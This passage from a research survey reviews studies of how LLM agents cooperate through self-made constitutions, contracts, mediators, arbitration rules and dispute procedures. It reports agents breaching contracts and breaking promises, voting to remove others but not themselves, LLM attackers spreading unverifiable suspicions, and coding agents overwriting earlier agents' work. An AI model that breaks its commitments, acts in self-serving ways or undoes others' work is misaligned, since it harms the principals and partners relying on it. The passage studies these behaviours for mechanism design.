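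The votes on removing an agent when there is too little fish show how agents treat a penalty they could receive themselves, although removal is not a sanction here because the agent has done nothing wrong. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent for removal, and 3 percent of the time when it named Qwen's own agent.

Rehm tested what influenced the votes by putting variations of the same removal law to the agents. The law won 8.3 percent of votes when it would remove a named agent at once, but 54.7 percent when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the agents mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the deferred law, so most understood what it would do. Support for the deferred law fell to 32.6 percent when the ballot named the future victim. Agents might therefore accept graduated sanctions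 if they vote on them before anyone knows who will break the rules. They could also pass harsh laws whose effects they would reject in a particular case.

Procedure also mattered to the agents. In a separate test, Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points when Rehm told them the agent would not survive. A graduated ladder of sanctions meets all three requirements, so agents may find it easier to accept than immediate exclusion.

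Other changes raised survival in the smallest lake. When the treasury began with 100 units, 27.5 percent of groups survived, nearly all of them by sharing out the reserve without removing anyone. Survival also rose to 27.5 percent when the models reasoned at greater length, because they passed more removal laws. Giving one agent the power to enact laws without a vote raised survival only to 15 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

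### Deliberated and evolved constitutions

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents made for themselves with rules found by an automated search. Groups of six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, played three games. Under deliberation, the agents began without rules and could propose amendments every ten turns, adopting them by majority vote. Under evolution, an LLM wrote candidate constitutions and kept revising those that scored better in simulation. The researchers then imposed the winning constitution on new groups.

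The stability score in the table below rises with productivity and survival and falls with conflict. An overseer removed the weakest agent at regular intervals, which limited the score to about 0.6.

| Game | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources on a grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

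The evolved constitutions were clearly better in the first two games, but the differences in trading were too small to be meaningful. Under the evolved rules for the public goods game, agents had to contribute all 10 tokens every round, announce that they would do so, and spend one token on punishing anyone who contributed less. None of the 30 deliberating groups proposed that agents spend tokens to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members.

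The constitutions suggest a narrower conclusion, that the agents were willing to make themselves liable to sanctions but left it to somebody else to carry them out. In 29 of the 30 groups, they adopted penalties for an authority to apply, such as a cut in the resources of members that contributed too little. The agents could read about these penalties, but the simulation had no authority to apply them, much as nobody enforced the threat of zero credit in DeepMind's swarm.

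Punishment also seems unlikely to explain the success of the evolved rules. The appendix defines conflict in the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and that share was zero in every run. The agents may have contributed because they feared punishment, or because the constitution told them to. Plain instructions had much less effect on the firms in *Institutional AI*, perhaps because their prompts also told them to maximise profit.

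Obedience becomes a problem when circumstances change. Niranjani and colleagues kept the evolved rules but lowered the game's multiplier on contributions. At 0.75, a contribution of 10 tokens returns only 7.5 to the whole group, so contributing anything wastes tokens.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
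| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved constitution went from best to worst because it still required agents to contribute everything. The deliberating agents could see the new multiplier and wrote rules to suit it. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with an evolved constitution and letting the agents amend it. The designer would then need to decide whether the agents may also amend the penalties, since members who expect to be penalized have a reason to vote to remove them.

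## Contracts and mediators

An authority can fine agents that never agreed to its rules, but contracts and mediators apply only to agents that choose to take part. A contract sets payments between agents, and a mediator makes decisions for them. Someone still has to enforce the payments or carry out the mediator's moves.

### How they change the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. The defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2.

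| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is strictly dominant. Any payment above 1 has this effect. If both agents cooperate, neither pays anything. If one defects, the payment moves points from the defector to the other agent, whereas peer punishment destroys them.

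The contract takes effect only if both agents sign. Each has a reason to sign, because otherwise they play the original game, in which both defect and get a payoff of 1. Requiring both signatures matters because agents do not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each commits to payments on its own, according to an earlier proof that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

A mediator needs no payments. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent if only that agent delegates. The table shows agent A's payoffs.

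| A's choice | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating gives A at least as much as any other choice, and more than defecting if B delegates too. But if A expects B to defect, delegating and defecting both give A 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, unlike under the signed contract. The mediator has to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If it cooperated when only A delegated, B could get 3 by defecting and would have no reason to delegate.

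### Six models in four games

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation, using the same models and games for all four. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points.

The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with three players. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both reach 2. In the trust game, an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner, who multiplies the money and then either shares it or keeps it.

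The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves. A contract set how many points a player would receive from the others, or give them, for each action. A mediator specified a move for each possible number of delegating players. Every agent proposed one design and then approved as many proposals as it liked. The design with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. The agents then decided whether to sign the contract or delegate to the mediator.

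Under repetition, the same players had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they met new partners and saw a record of the last three rounds. The short record covered the partner's own games, and the long record added the earlier games of the partner's former partners, and so on.

In theory, all these mechanisms can support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some combination of actions to an equilibrium of the original game, contracts and mediators can each produce those better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the long record can too, if another round is likely enough. For the short record, they prove only that a Nash equilibrium can produce these payoffs, and it may rest on threats that players would not want to carry out.

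In the proof for mediators, every agent proposes the design in the example above, approves only that design, and defects if any other design wins. No agent gains by departing from this plan on its own. For contracts, the agents do the same with a contract whose payments are large enough to make cooperation dominant. But agents that reject every contract and always defect are also in equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome LLM agents will reach.

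The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The scores for single games are calculated from the published payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
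| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Almost all of the contracts' lead over mediators comes from the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and in that game a single holdout eliminates the other players' gain from contributing. If two of the three players contribute, each contributor gets 1, the same as if nobody had contributed, while the holdout gets 2.

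The ranking also depends on the kind of problem. In a fifth game, the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together. Neither gains by letting the other down, so they only need to trust each other to turn up. The average payoff, out of a possible 5, was 4.96 and 4.89 with the two forms of reputation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediators, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 without a mechanism. Contracts may have complicated an easy problem for the weaker models.

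### Selection, information and sample size

The last column of the table gives the results of a simulation by Tewolde and colleagues in which users moved to better-performing models. All six models began with equal shares, and over 1,000 steps those that earned more against the current population gained share from those that earned less. Without a mechanism, this selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, but with one it favoured models that cooperated reliably with each other.

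No model learned during this simulation, so a score of 1.00 means the models best suited to the mechanism took over. Mediators caught up with contracts because the models that failed to delegate lost most of their share. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that competition between users would strengthen cooperation under these mechanisms and weaken it without them.

Weaker models could also rely on stronger ones to design the rules. For most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every participant's approval in 70 to 90 percent of cases. A group therefore needs only one agent that can write a good contract, as long as the others recognise that it is good.

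The poor results for reputation are harder to explain, because the long record should in theory help agents distinguish a justified refusal from an ordinary defection. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58 percent of cases, far more than under the other mechanisms. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

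Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the difference comes from how easily agents can use each mechanism to decide what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator leaves only the choice of whether to delegate, but an agent with a long record has to work out what that record predicts. The agents also had no agreed norm for judging past behaviour. Tewolde therefore treats the ranking as a comparison of particular designs that other versions of reputation might overturn. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, for instance, gossip gave agents a verdict on each donor as well as a record of events.

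It isn't clear that the extra information did harm. When Tewolde and colleagues reran the prisoner's dilemma with four other combinations of record length and chance of another round, results were better with the long record than with the short one in two cases and worse in the other two.

Each combination of models was run only three times, so results for single models and pairings are unreliable. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 ± 0.62 points, although the whole range from universal defection to full cooperation is only 1 to 1.5. The average over all models was much more precise, at 1.44 ± 0.003, because payments between players cancel out. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mechanisms than about which model to use.

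### Contracts for a longer task

Agents in real projects have to agree on more than one payment for each action. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tests contracts in CT-Bench, a game in which two players cross a board of 16 coloured squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour, but one player's chips are almost all red and the other's are almost all blue. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that fails scores 0. Players can promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, and can later break the promise.

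On 40 of the 80 boards, only the red player can finish alone. Suppose red can finish in six moves, leaving it with 10 chips and 70 points. Blue needs two red chips to finish. If red supplies them, red drops to 60 points and blue rises from 0 to 80, so red has no reason to help unless blue compensates it. If blue gives red 15 points after finishing, red ends with 75 and blue with 65.

Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds of contract, each of which the players negotiated before their first move:

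- A points contract transfers up to 20 points when a player finishes, as in the example.
- A formal contract lists the squares on which one player will pay for the other. A program makes the payments, and a player that can't pay scores 0.
- A plain-language contract also covers squares, but its terms remain in the negotiation transcript. An LLM judge rereads the transcript at each move to decide whether the contract applies.

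The table gives averages for six models, each playing against a copy of itself. The last column covers only the boards on which red can finish alone.

| Contract | Share of best joint score | Both players finished | Both did better than alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Formal | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Plain language | 75% | 57% | 9% |

Formal contracts helped most, but nearly all of the improvement came from three models. With GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, both players finished in 26 to 44 percent of games without a contract and in 68 to 80 percent with a formal one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama Maverick seldom broke promises and had less room to improve. Llama Scout broke about half of its promises, and a formal contract didn't help it.

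On the asymmetric boards, formal contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player could have asked for more, but 49 percent of these contracts gave both players the same number of squares. Points contracts were often lopsided, with only one player due any points on 39 percent of the asymmetric boards. The stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's chips and position, compared with 5.1 when they could not.

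Plain-language contracts did the most harm on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished in 46 percent of those games, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with a formal one. The judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approvals, so wrongly approved moves do not explain the gap. Both kinds of contract also covered roughly 2.6 squares per game, when the players needed 4. Players with formal contracts made up the difference through further deals, but those with plain-language contracts made half as many and cited the existing contract in 94 percent of their refusals.

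The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formal language. Players with a formal contract saw a list of the agreed squares and had to confirm it, while the others had only a long conversation to look back on. A short summary in plain language, confirmed by both sides, might work just as well.

Wyse and colleagues also let agents swap chips on the spot instead of promising future payments. Even without a contract, both players then did better than they would have alone on 20 percent of the asymmetric boards, compared with none when they relied on promises. Agents that can trade simultaneously may not need a contract.

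### Breach penalties in a simulated market

In a market simulation, contracts did slightly worse than having no mechanism. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for each unit of the other two that it consumed. An agent could cheat by accepting a trade, taking its partner's goods and delivering nothing. After round 50, the researchers gradually added 16 "trolls" programmed always to cheat.

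Under contracts, an agent that failed to deliver paid its partner 6. Under mediation, two agents could let a neutral program carry out both sides of a trade, so neither could cheat. The agents proposed and voted on the mediator's rules, as in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues. The table shows the average total utility of honest agents.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | All 200 rounds |
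|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting and forming trade links | 339 | 1,352 |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 685 |

The agents already traded profitably without a mechanism, probably because they kept meeting the same partners and remembered who had cheated. Contracts could therefore help less than in a game played once. Contracts also took several steps to use, and agents rejected or ignored 1,448 of the 4,817 proposed. The mediator was free, and an agent could use it with a single action.

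Of the 3,330 contracts that came due, agents breached 21.3 percent. Some of these breaches probably came from the trolls. A fixed penalty is also too small for large deals. If an agent takes its partner's goods and trades its own elsewhere for goods worth 3 a unit, it gains by breaching any contract for more than two units. A penalty that rises with the size of the deal would avoid this.

Ng and Shen then replaced the trolls with LLM agents and tried six versions of a prompt for attacking the mediated market. The most damaging attack reduced utility by 13.3 percent by spreading suspicions that honest agents could not check and flooding them with bad offers. But an early version of the prompt raised utility by 14 percent. Ng and Shen think those attackers helped by adding trade, but each condition ran only once, so chance may also have contributed. Differences of this size, including the 7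 percent by which contracts fell short of communication alone, are therefore weak evidence. The mediator's 29 percent lead is more convincing, though it also needs to be replicated.

### Checking messages during negotiation

A negotiation can fail before the agents agree on a contract. Many agents now communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google for delegating and negotiating tasks, and use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) from Anthropic. These protocols carry messages without checking whether an offer is valid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a program that sits between the agents and checks each message before delivering it.

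The program checks a message against the rules of the negotiation, such as turn order, a fixed deadline, and a ban on allocating more than the whole of an item. It returns invalid messages to the sender and delivers questionable ones with a warning, for example when an agent's new offer is worse for itself than its previous one.

In one test, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 a unit and B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. An equal split is worth 300 in total, while giving each agent all of its preferred good is worth 400. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two small Llama models. The table shows the average value of the agreements reached, as a percentage of the best possible value, with the standard deviation in brackets.

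| Model | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (10) | 76 (15) | 78 (8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76 (9) | 84 (7) | 83 (6) |

Checking made results more consistent but hardly raised the average. The smaller model still did little better than an equal split. A valid offer can still be poor, and the program doesn't search for better deals.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials, and Llama 3.1 did so in one. Llama 3.1's bids ranged from 75 to 100, but the next-highest value was 65, so it won every time and its errors made no difference. Against a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item that was worth 90 to the bidder and available for 80.

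In a third test, three agents had to agree on who would do which of five tasks, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts. They had six rounds to settle on exactly the same assignment, so the protocol may have been as much of an obstacle as the models.

### What the designs assume

A contract can tie payments only to actions that someone can observe. As with fines, payments must be larger when detection is imperfect, so the payment of 2 in the example would no longer deter an agent whose defections go unnoticed half the time. In a codebase, automatic tests could show whether an agent delivered a feature, but not whether it left useful notes for the next agent.

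The agents must also be able to pay. An agent may have spent its budget by the time it breaches, or its principal may not allow it to transfer money. A deposit solves the first problem but ties up resources. Some benefits can't be transferred, and payment in another form may not be worth as much to the recipient.

A mediator does not require payments, but it needs control over the agents' actions. It must follow its published rule, and agents must not be able to bypass it. If an agent could delegate its move and then change the code directly, the others would lose the protection that made delegating worthwhile.

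Both mechanisms serve only those who take part, and they can harm others. In the Cournot market described earlier, a firm gains 200 by breaking a cartel, so a contract that made it pay its partner more than 200 if it did so would preserve the cartel at the buyers' expense. Tewolde recommends testing for such harm and publishing a "mechanism card" with each design that lists its requirements, guarantees and known failures.

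### Whether simple contracts are enough

Human contracts are long because they try to anticipate what could go wrong. Agents might not need long contracts, since much of their work is short and routine. In support of this view, Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts with one number per action brought several models close to full cooperation, although nothing in their games could change after the agents signed.

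In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a customer agent and a supplier agent negotiated a catering contract and carried it out over several weeks, while prices shifted and food spoiled or got lost on the way. When uncertainty was low, the agents agreed on efficient contracts. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides, and the agents did worse than a simple negotiating formula. They seldom added clauses for unexpected events unless the prompt told them to.

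Such a clause can leave both parties better off. Suppose a caterer agrees to supply 10 meals at 10 each. A meal is worth 12 to the customer and normally costs 6 to make, but there is a one in five chance that it will cost 14. If the caterer has to deliver regardless, the customer gains 20 and the caterer gains 24 on average, but at the higher cost each meal costs more to make than it is worth to the customer. If they agree to cancel the order in that case and set the price at 9.40 otherwise, the customer gains 20.8 on average and the caterer 27.2.

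When nothing enforced a contract, the agents in Sajja and colleagues' tests breached it against cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, depending on the model and setting. Making the contract easier to fulfil did not stop the breaches. Telling agents to comply, or giving them institutional incentives to do so, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents also earned significantly less.

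Simple contracts therefore seem enough when there are few possible actions, everyone can see them, and little changes before the work is done. Outside those conditions, agents can fall short of the best group result even when contracts are enforced. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that if contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents achieve and what would be best for the group. This is compatible with the theorem of Tewolde and colleagues because their contracts can attach a payment to every action in the game. Agents in a changing project can't list every action in advance, so they need a way to renegotiate or to settle what the contract requires when something unforeseen happens.

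## Arbitration of competing requests and disputes

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, an arbiter can settle the matter. The arbiter may have to choose between incompatible requests before anyone acts, or judge afterwards whether somebody broke an agreement. It can choose between requests by drawing lots, since nobody has done anything wrong yet, but to judge a dispute it needs evidence of what the parties agreed and what they did.

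### Allocating a single slot

Suppose agents A and B both request the last free slot on a test server. The slot is worth 8 to A and 5 to B, but the platform that runs the server does not have these figures.

| Rule | Who gets the slot | Average value of its use | How an agent can win more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The agent that asks first | 6.5 if both are equally likely to be first | Ask sooner and more often |
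| Lottery | Either, with equal chances | 6.5 | Enter under several names |
| Priority by trust score | The agent with the better record, say B | 5 | Build up its record |
| Second-price auction | A, which pays 5 | 8 | Bid more |

First come, first served is easy to run but rewards speed, which is why the agents in Anthropic's job queue sent 30 requests a second. If the slot goes to whichever agent spends more on sending requests, and neither gets its spending back, the contest is what game theorists call an all-pay auction. In equilibrium, A and B together spend about 4 on average, and A wins 69 percent of the time. Their combined gain after this spending is only 3, less than half of what a lottery would give them. A refused agent can ask again immediately, and next time it may reserve slots early in case it needs them.

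A lottery removes the reason to hurry. An agent that loses can only wait for the next draw, where its chances are the same. But the platform must ensure that each agent has only one ticket. If B enters as three agents, it wins three times out of four, and the average value of the slot's use falls to 5.75.

Priority by trust score gives agents a reason to behave well, but it ignores how much each agent needs the slot now. A refused agent can try to improve its record, but if it needs slots to do that, it will fall further behind.

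The second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, is the VCG mechanism for a single item, so neither agent can gain by misstating its value. If B bid 9 to beat A, it would pay A's bid of 8 for a slot worth 5 to B. When B loses, it has no reason to ask again, because winning would have cost more than the slot is worth. But bids depend on budgets as well as values. If A had only 4 left to spend, B would win and pay 4, and a principal with enough money could buy every slot.

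Letting agents resell slots can correct a poor allocation. If B wins the slot, A could buy it for 6.5, leaving each 1.5 better off. But agents would then have a reason to claim slots they don't need in order to sell them.

### How the order of requests changes the outcome

An arbitration rule can also be hidden in the software that processes agents' actions. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five such rules on a grid where two agents cannot occupy the same square. The agents choose their moves at the same time, and the software then decides which moves succeed.

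In one test, six agents stand in a line with a free square in front, and each wants to move one square forward. If the software processes the requests one by one from front to back, all six agents move. If it starts at the back, only the front agent moves, because every other agent's target is still occupied when its turn comes. Chen and colleagues tried all 720 orders and got six different outcomes. When several agents wanted the same square, one-by-one processing gave four. The other four rules process all the requests together, and with priorities held fixed, each gave the same result in every order.

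Removing the effect of order was not enough to make a rule useful. Chen and colleagues gave agents 24 time steps to reach their goals, either through a narrow doorway or via a central square they all had to visit. The last column of the table shows how many agents in the doorway test failed to move eight or more times in a row.

| Rule | Six agents, doorway: reached goal | Four agents, central square: reached goal | Doorway: long waits |
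|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone who wants the same square | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Process requests one by one | 90% | 100% | 4% |
| Fixed priority | 92% | 100% | 8% |
| Random tickets | 90% | 100% | 7% |
| Rotating priority | 89% | 100% | 8% |

When competing requests are all refused, the agents tend to make the same requests again and block each other again. Any rule that picked a winner did far better than refusing everyone. The differences between those rules were small, so a designer could choose among them on other grounds, such as whether a rule always favours the same agents, as a fixed priority does.

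Checking each request separately can also lead to conflicts. An older version of the software approved every request that was valid on its own, so when four agents wanted to use an object with room for fewer than four, it approved them all, regardless of the order of the requests.

The agents in these tests followed scripts. Chen and colleagues also examined 5,379 proposals from LLM agents in earlier runs, but no two agents in those runs had competed for the same square. The results therefore show how the rules work, but not how LLM agents respond to refusal. An LLM agent might look for another route, or it might become more aggressive, as Anthropic's migration agents did.

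### Conflicting changes to shared code

Coding agents usually work on separate copies of a program and submit their changes as pull requests, proposals to merge those changes into the shared version. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 577,045 pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time. Only 7.38 percent of the pairs changed a file in common, and in a third of those cases the shared files were all documentation, configuration or similar files.

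Shared files are a poor guide to conflict. Subramanian and colleagues tried to merge 715 pairs and found 167 textual conflicts. In 79 of these, the two agents had not changed any of the same files. This can happen when the agents start from different versions of the program. The merging software compares both copies with their last common version, so it also counts changes that one copy already contained before the agent began. They could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. The sample contained an unusually high share of pairs from different companies' agents, so it doesn't show how often conflicts occur in general.

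A system in which agents claim the files they plan to edit would therefore miss many conflicts. It would also miss a lot of duplicated work. Of 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly the same title, 80 percent had no changed file in common.

Making agents take turns prevents overlaps but slows the work. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 codebases under different schedules. Handling pull requests strictly in order of arrival prevented all overlaps but lengthened the total time by a median of 167 percent. A program that delayed only the pull requests it predicted would overlap prevented 92 percent of overlaps and added 65 percent to the total time. Perfect prediction would have added 33 percent. The replay assumed that agents would have made the same changes regardless of when they started. Trial merges take a median of only 0.02 seconds per pair, so a platform can test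 every pair for textual conflicts once the code exists.

Agents can claim tasks instead of files. *Before the Pull Request* tested this with grite, the system whose shared task record and advisory leases eliminated duplicate work. For groups of 32 agents, the table separates the effect of the leases, which act as locks, from that of the shared record of finished tasks.

| | Share of finished work that was duplicate | Conflicting edits | Distinct tasks finished per round |
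|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

A lock stops two agents from working on a task at the same time. Once an agent finishes and releases the lock, another agent can take it and repeat the task, unless a record shows that the task is done. The agents in the test were scripted and respected every lock, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent ignores one because its principal is in a hurry.

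Some conflicts call for a solution that satisfies both requests. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents requests from different developers. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests require changes to the same code, and the obvious solutions clash. For instance, one developer wants a function's next argument to select fields, while the other wants it to switch on compact output. Adding two arguments would satisfy both. In "complementary" tasks, the agents write parts that have to fit together. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 agents satisfied both requests on a set of 85 tasks.

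| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that delegates each request to a helper | 58% | 77% |
| Second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 77% |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| At the same time, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| At the same time, with messages | 20% | 63% |
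| Same, and each knows the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Messages helped little because agents read them too late. They never opened about a third of the messages, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their own first edit. Telling each agent what the other's developer wanted helped far more. In 85 percent of conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents then agreed on which of them would own the contested code. The share of runs with conflicting edits fell from 67 to 18 percent. Runs succeeded 61 percent of the time when the agents named an owner and 29 percent when they did not, although naming an owner may also have been easier on the simpler tasks.

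An arbiter could pick the code's owner at random, since having only one owner often matters more than which agent it is. The owner would still need to know what both developers want. The arbiter would only need to see requests that touch the same code, so it would not have to collect the requests of thousands of developers, which Mediratta and colleagues argue no central arbiter could do.

Taking turns can favour the agent that goes last. On contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23 percent of hand-offs. When agents overwrote earlier work, the first developer's request succeeded in 37 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent otherwise. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15 to 30 percent of hand-offs across both kinds of task. The agents often treated their predecessor's edits as failed attempts at their own task.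 An arbiter that makes agents take turns should therefore check that the first request still works after the second agent finishes.

### A dispute from filing to appeal

Disputes about finished work need a longer procedure. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, sets one out for sales between agents. The document is a draft by one author at the company SwarmSync.AI, and no standards body has adopted it. Suppose a buyer's agent orders a cleaned data set from a seller's agent for $400. Under the draft's rules for sales of up to $1,000, a dispute would go as follows:

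1. Before the sale, the buyer's principal signs a document that names a pool of arbitrators. The order lists checks that the data set has to pass, and a payment service holds the $400 in escrow, out of reach of both sides.
2. The buyer has 72 hours to object after delivery. Its agent can flag a problem, but only the principal can file a dispute, for a fee of 10 percent, here $40. If nobody objects, the seller gets the money.
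3. Both sides submit evidence, up to 20 files. Each entry in the log contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so later changes are easy to detect.
4. A program decides questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a signature is valid or an agent exceeded its authority. For anything else, the system draws a panel of AI arbitrators at random from the pool, and the panel has four hours to rule. Disputes over larger sums go to human arbitrators.
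5. The panel can release the money, refund it or split it. If it awards the buyer 30 percent, the payment service sends $120 to the buyer and $280 to the seller.
6. The losing side has 12 hours to appeal to a panel of five, at least four of whom must agree.

The evidence log proves what an agent did, but not whether the result was good enough. Stone cites data from Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, where about 40 percent of cases are disputes over unclear terms. A log can also lose its last entries undetected. Chen and colleagues tested a similar log and detected all 1,332 alterations they made, but only because they had kept a separate record of how the log ended. Without that record, all 144 shortened versions passed the checks. An arbitrator or another third party should therefore hold a copy of the log's latest fingerprint.

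The fee discourages unfounded complaints, but only up to a point. A buyer who wins gets the $40 back along with the $400, and a buyer who loses a frivolous case forfeits the fee. If *x* is the chance that the panel wrongly sides with the buyer, a false complaint pays on average when

400*x* > 40(1 − *x*),

or when *x* is greater than 1 in 11. A losing buyer who brings new evidence forfeits only half the fee, and the threshold then falls to 1 in 21. A 10 percent fee therefore works only if the arbitrators are rarely wrong.

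Under Stone's table of parameters, the buyer gets a refund if the panel misses its deadline, so a buyer could also gain by overloading the arbitrators. Elsewhere, the draft recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a new panel, which removes that incentive.

### Testing LLMs on Polymarket disputes

Polymarket is a website where people bet on real events. When a bet ends, someone proposes the outcome and puts up a deposit. The proposed outcome stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If the dispute escalates, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome.

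In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five LLMs with web search to decide 259 disputed bets. Each model decided every case three times, and the majority answer was taken as its decision. The table shows how often that decision matched the final outcome on Polymarket, and how often the model gave the same answer all three times.

| Model | Matched the outcome | Same answer three times |
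|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The best models agreed with the official outcome in about nine out of ten disputed cases, but that outcome is not always a reliable standard of truth. Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the voters ruled that this was not a suit, which angered many traders. A model that disagreed with the voters would count as wrong in this test.

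Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before each decision, but a model with web search could still have come across later reports. They also didn't compare the models with a simple rule such as always answering "no", which could have done well too if most of the disputed bets ended that way.

Even so, the test gives a rough idea of how Stone's fee might work. If an AI panel wrongly sided with buyers in one case out of ten, false complaints would be profitable on average. Many false complaints would probably be easier to reject than these disputes, but dishonest buyers could choose cases with the least clear terms.

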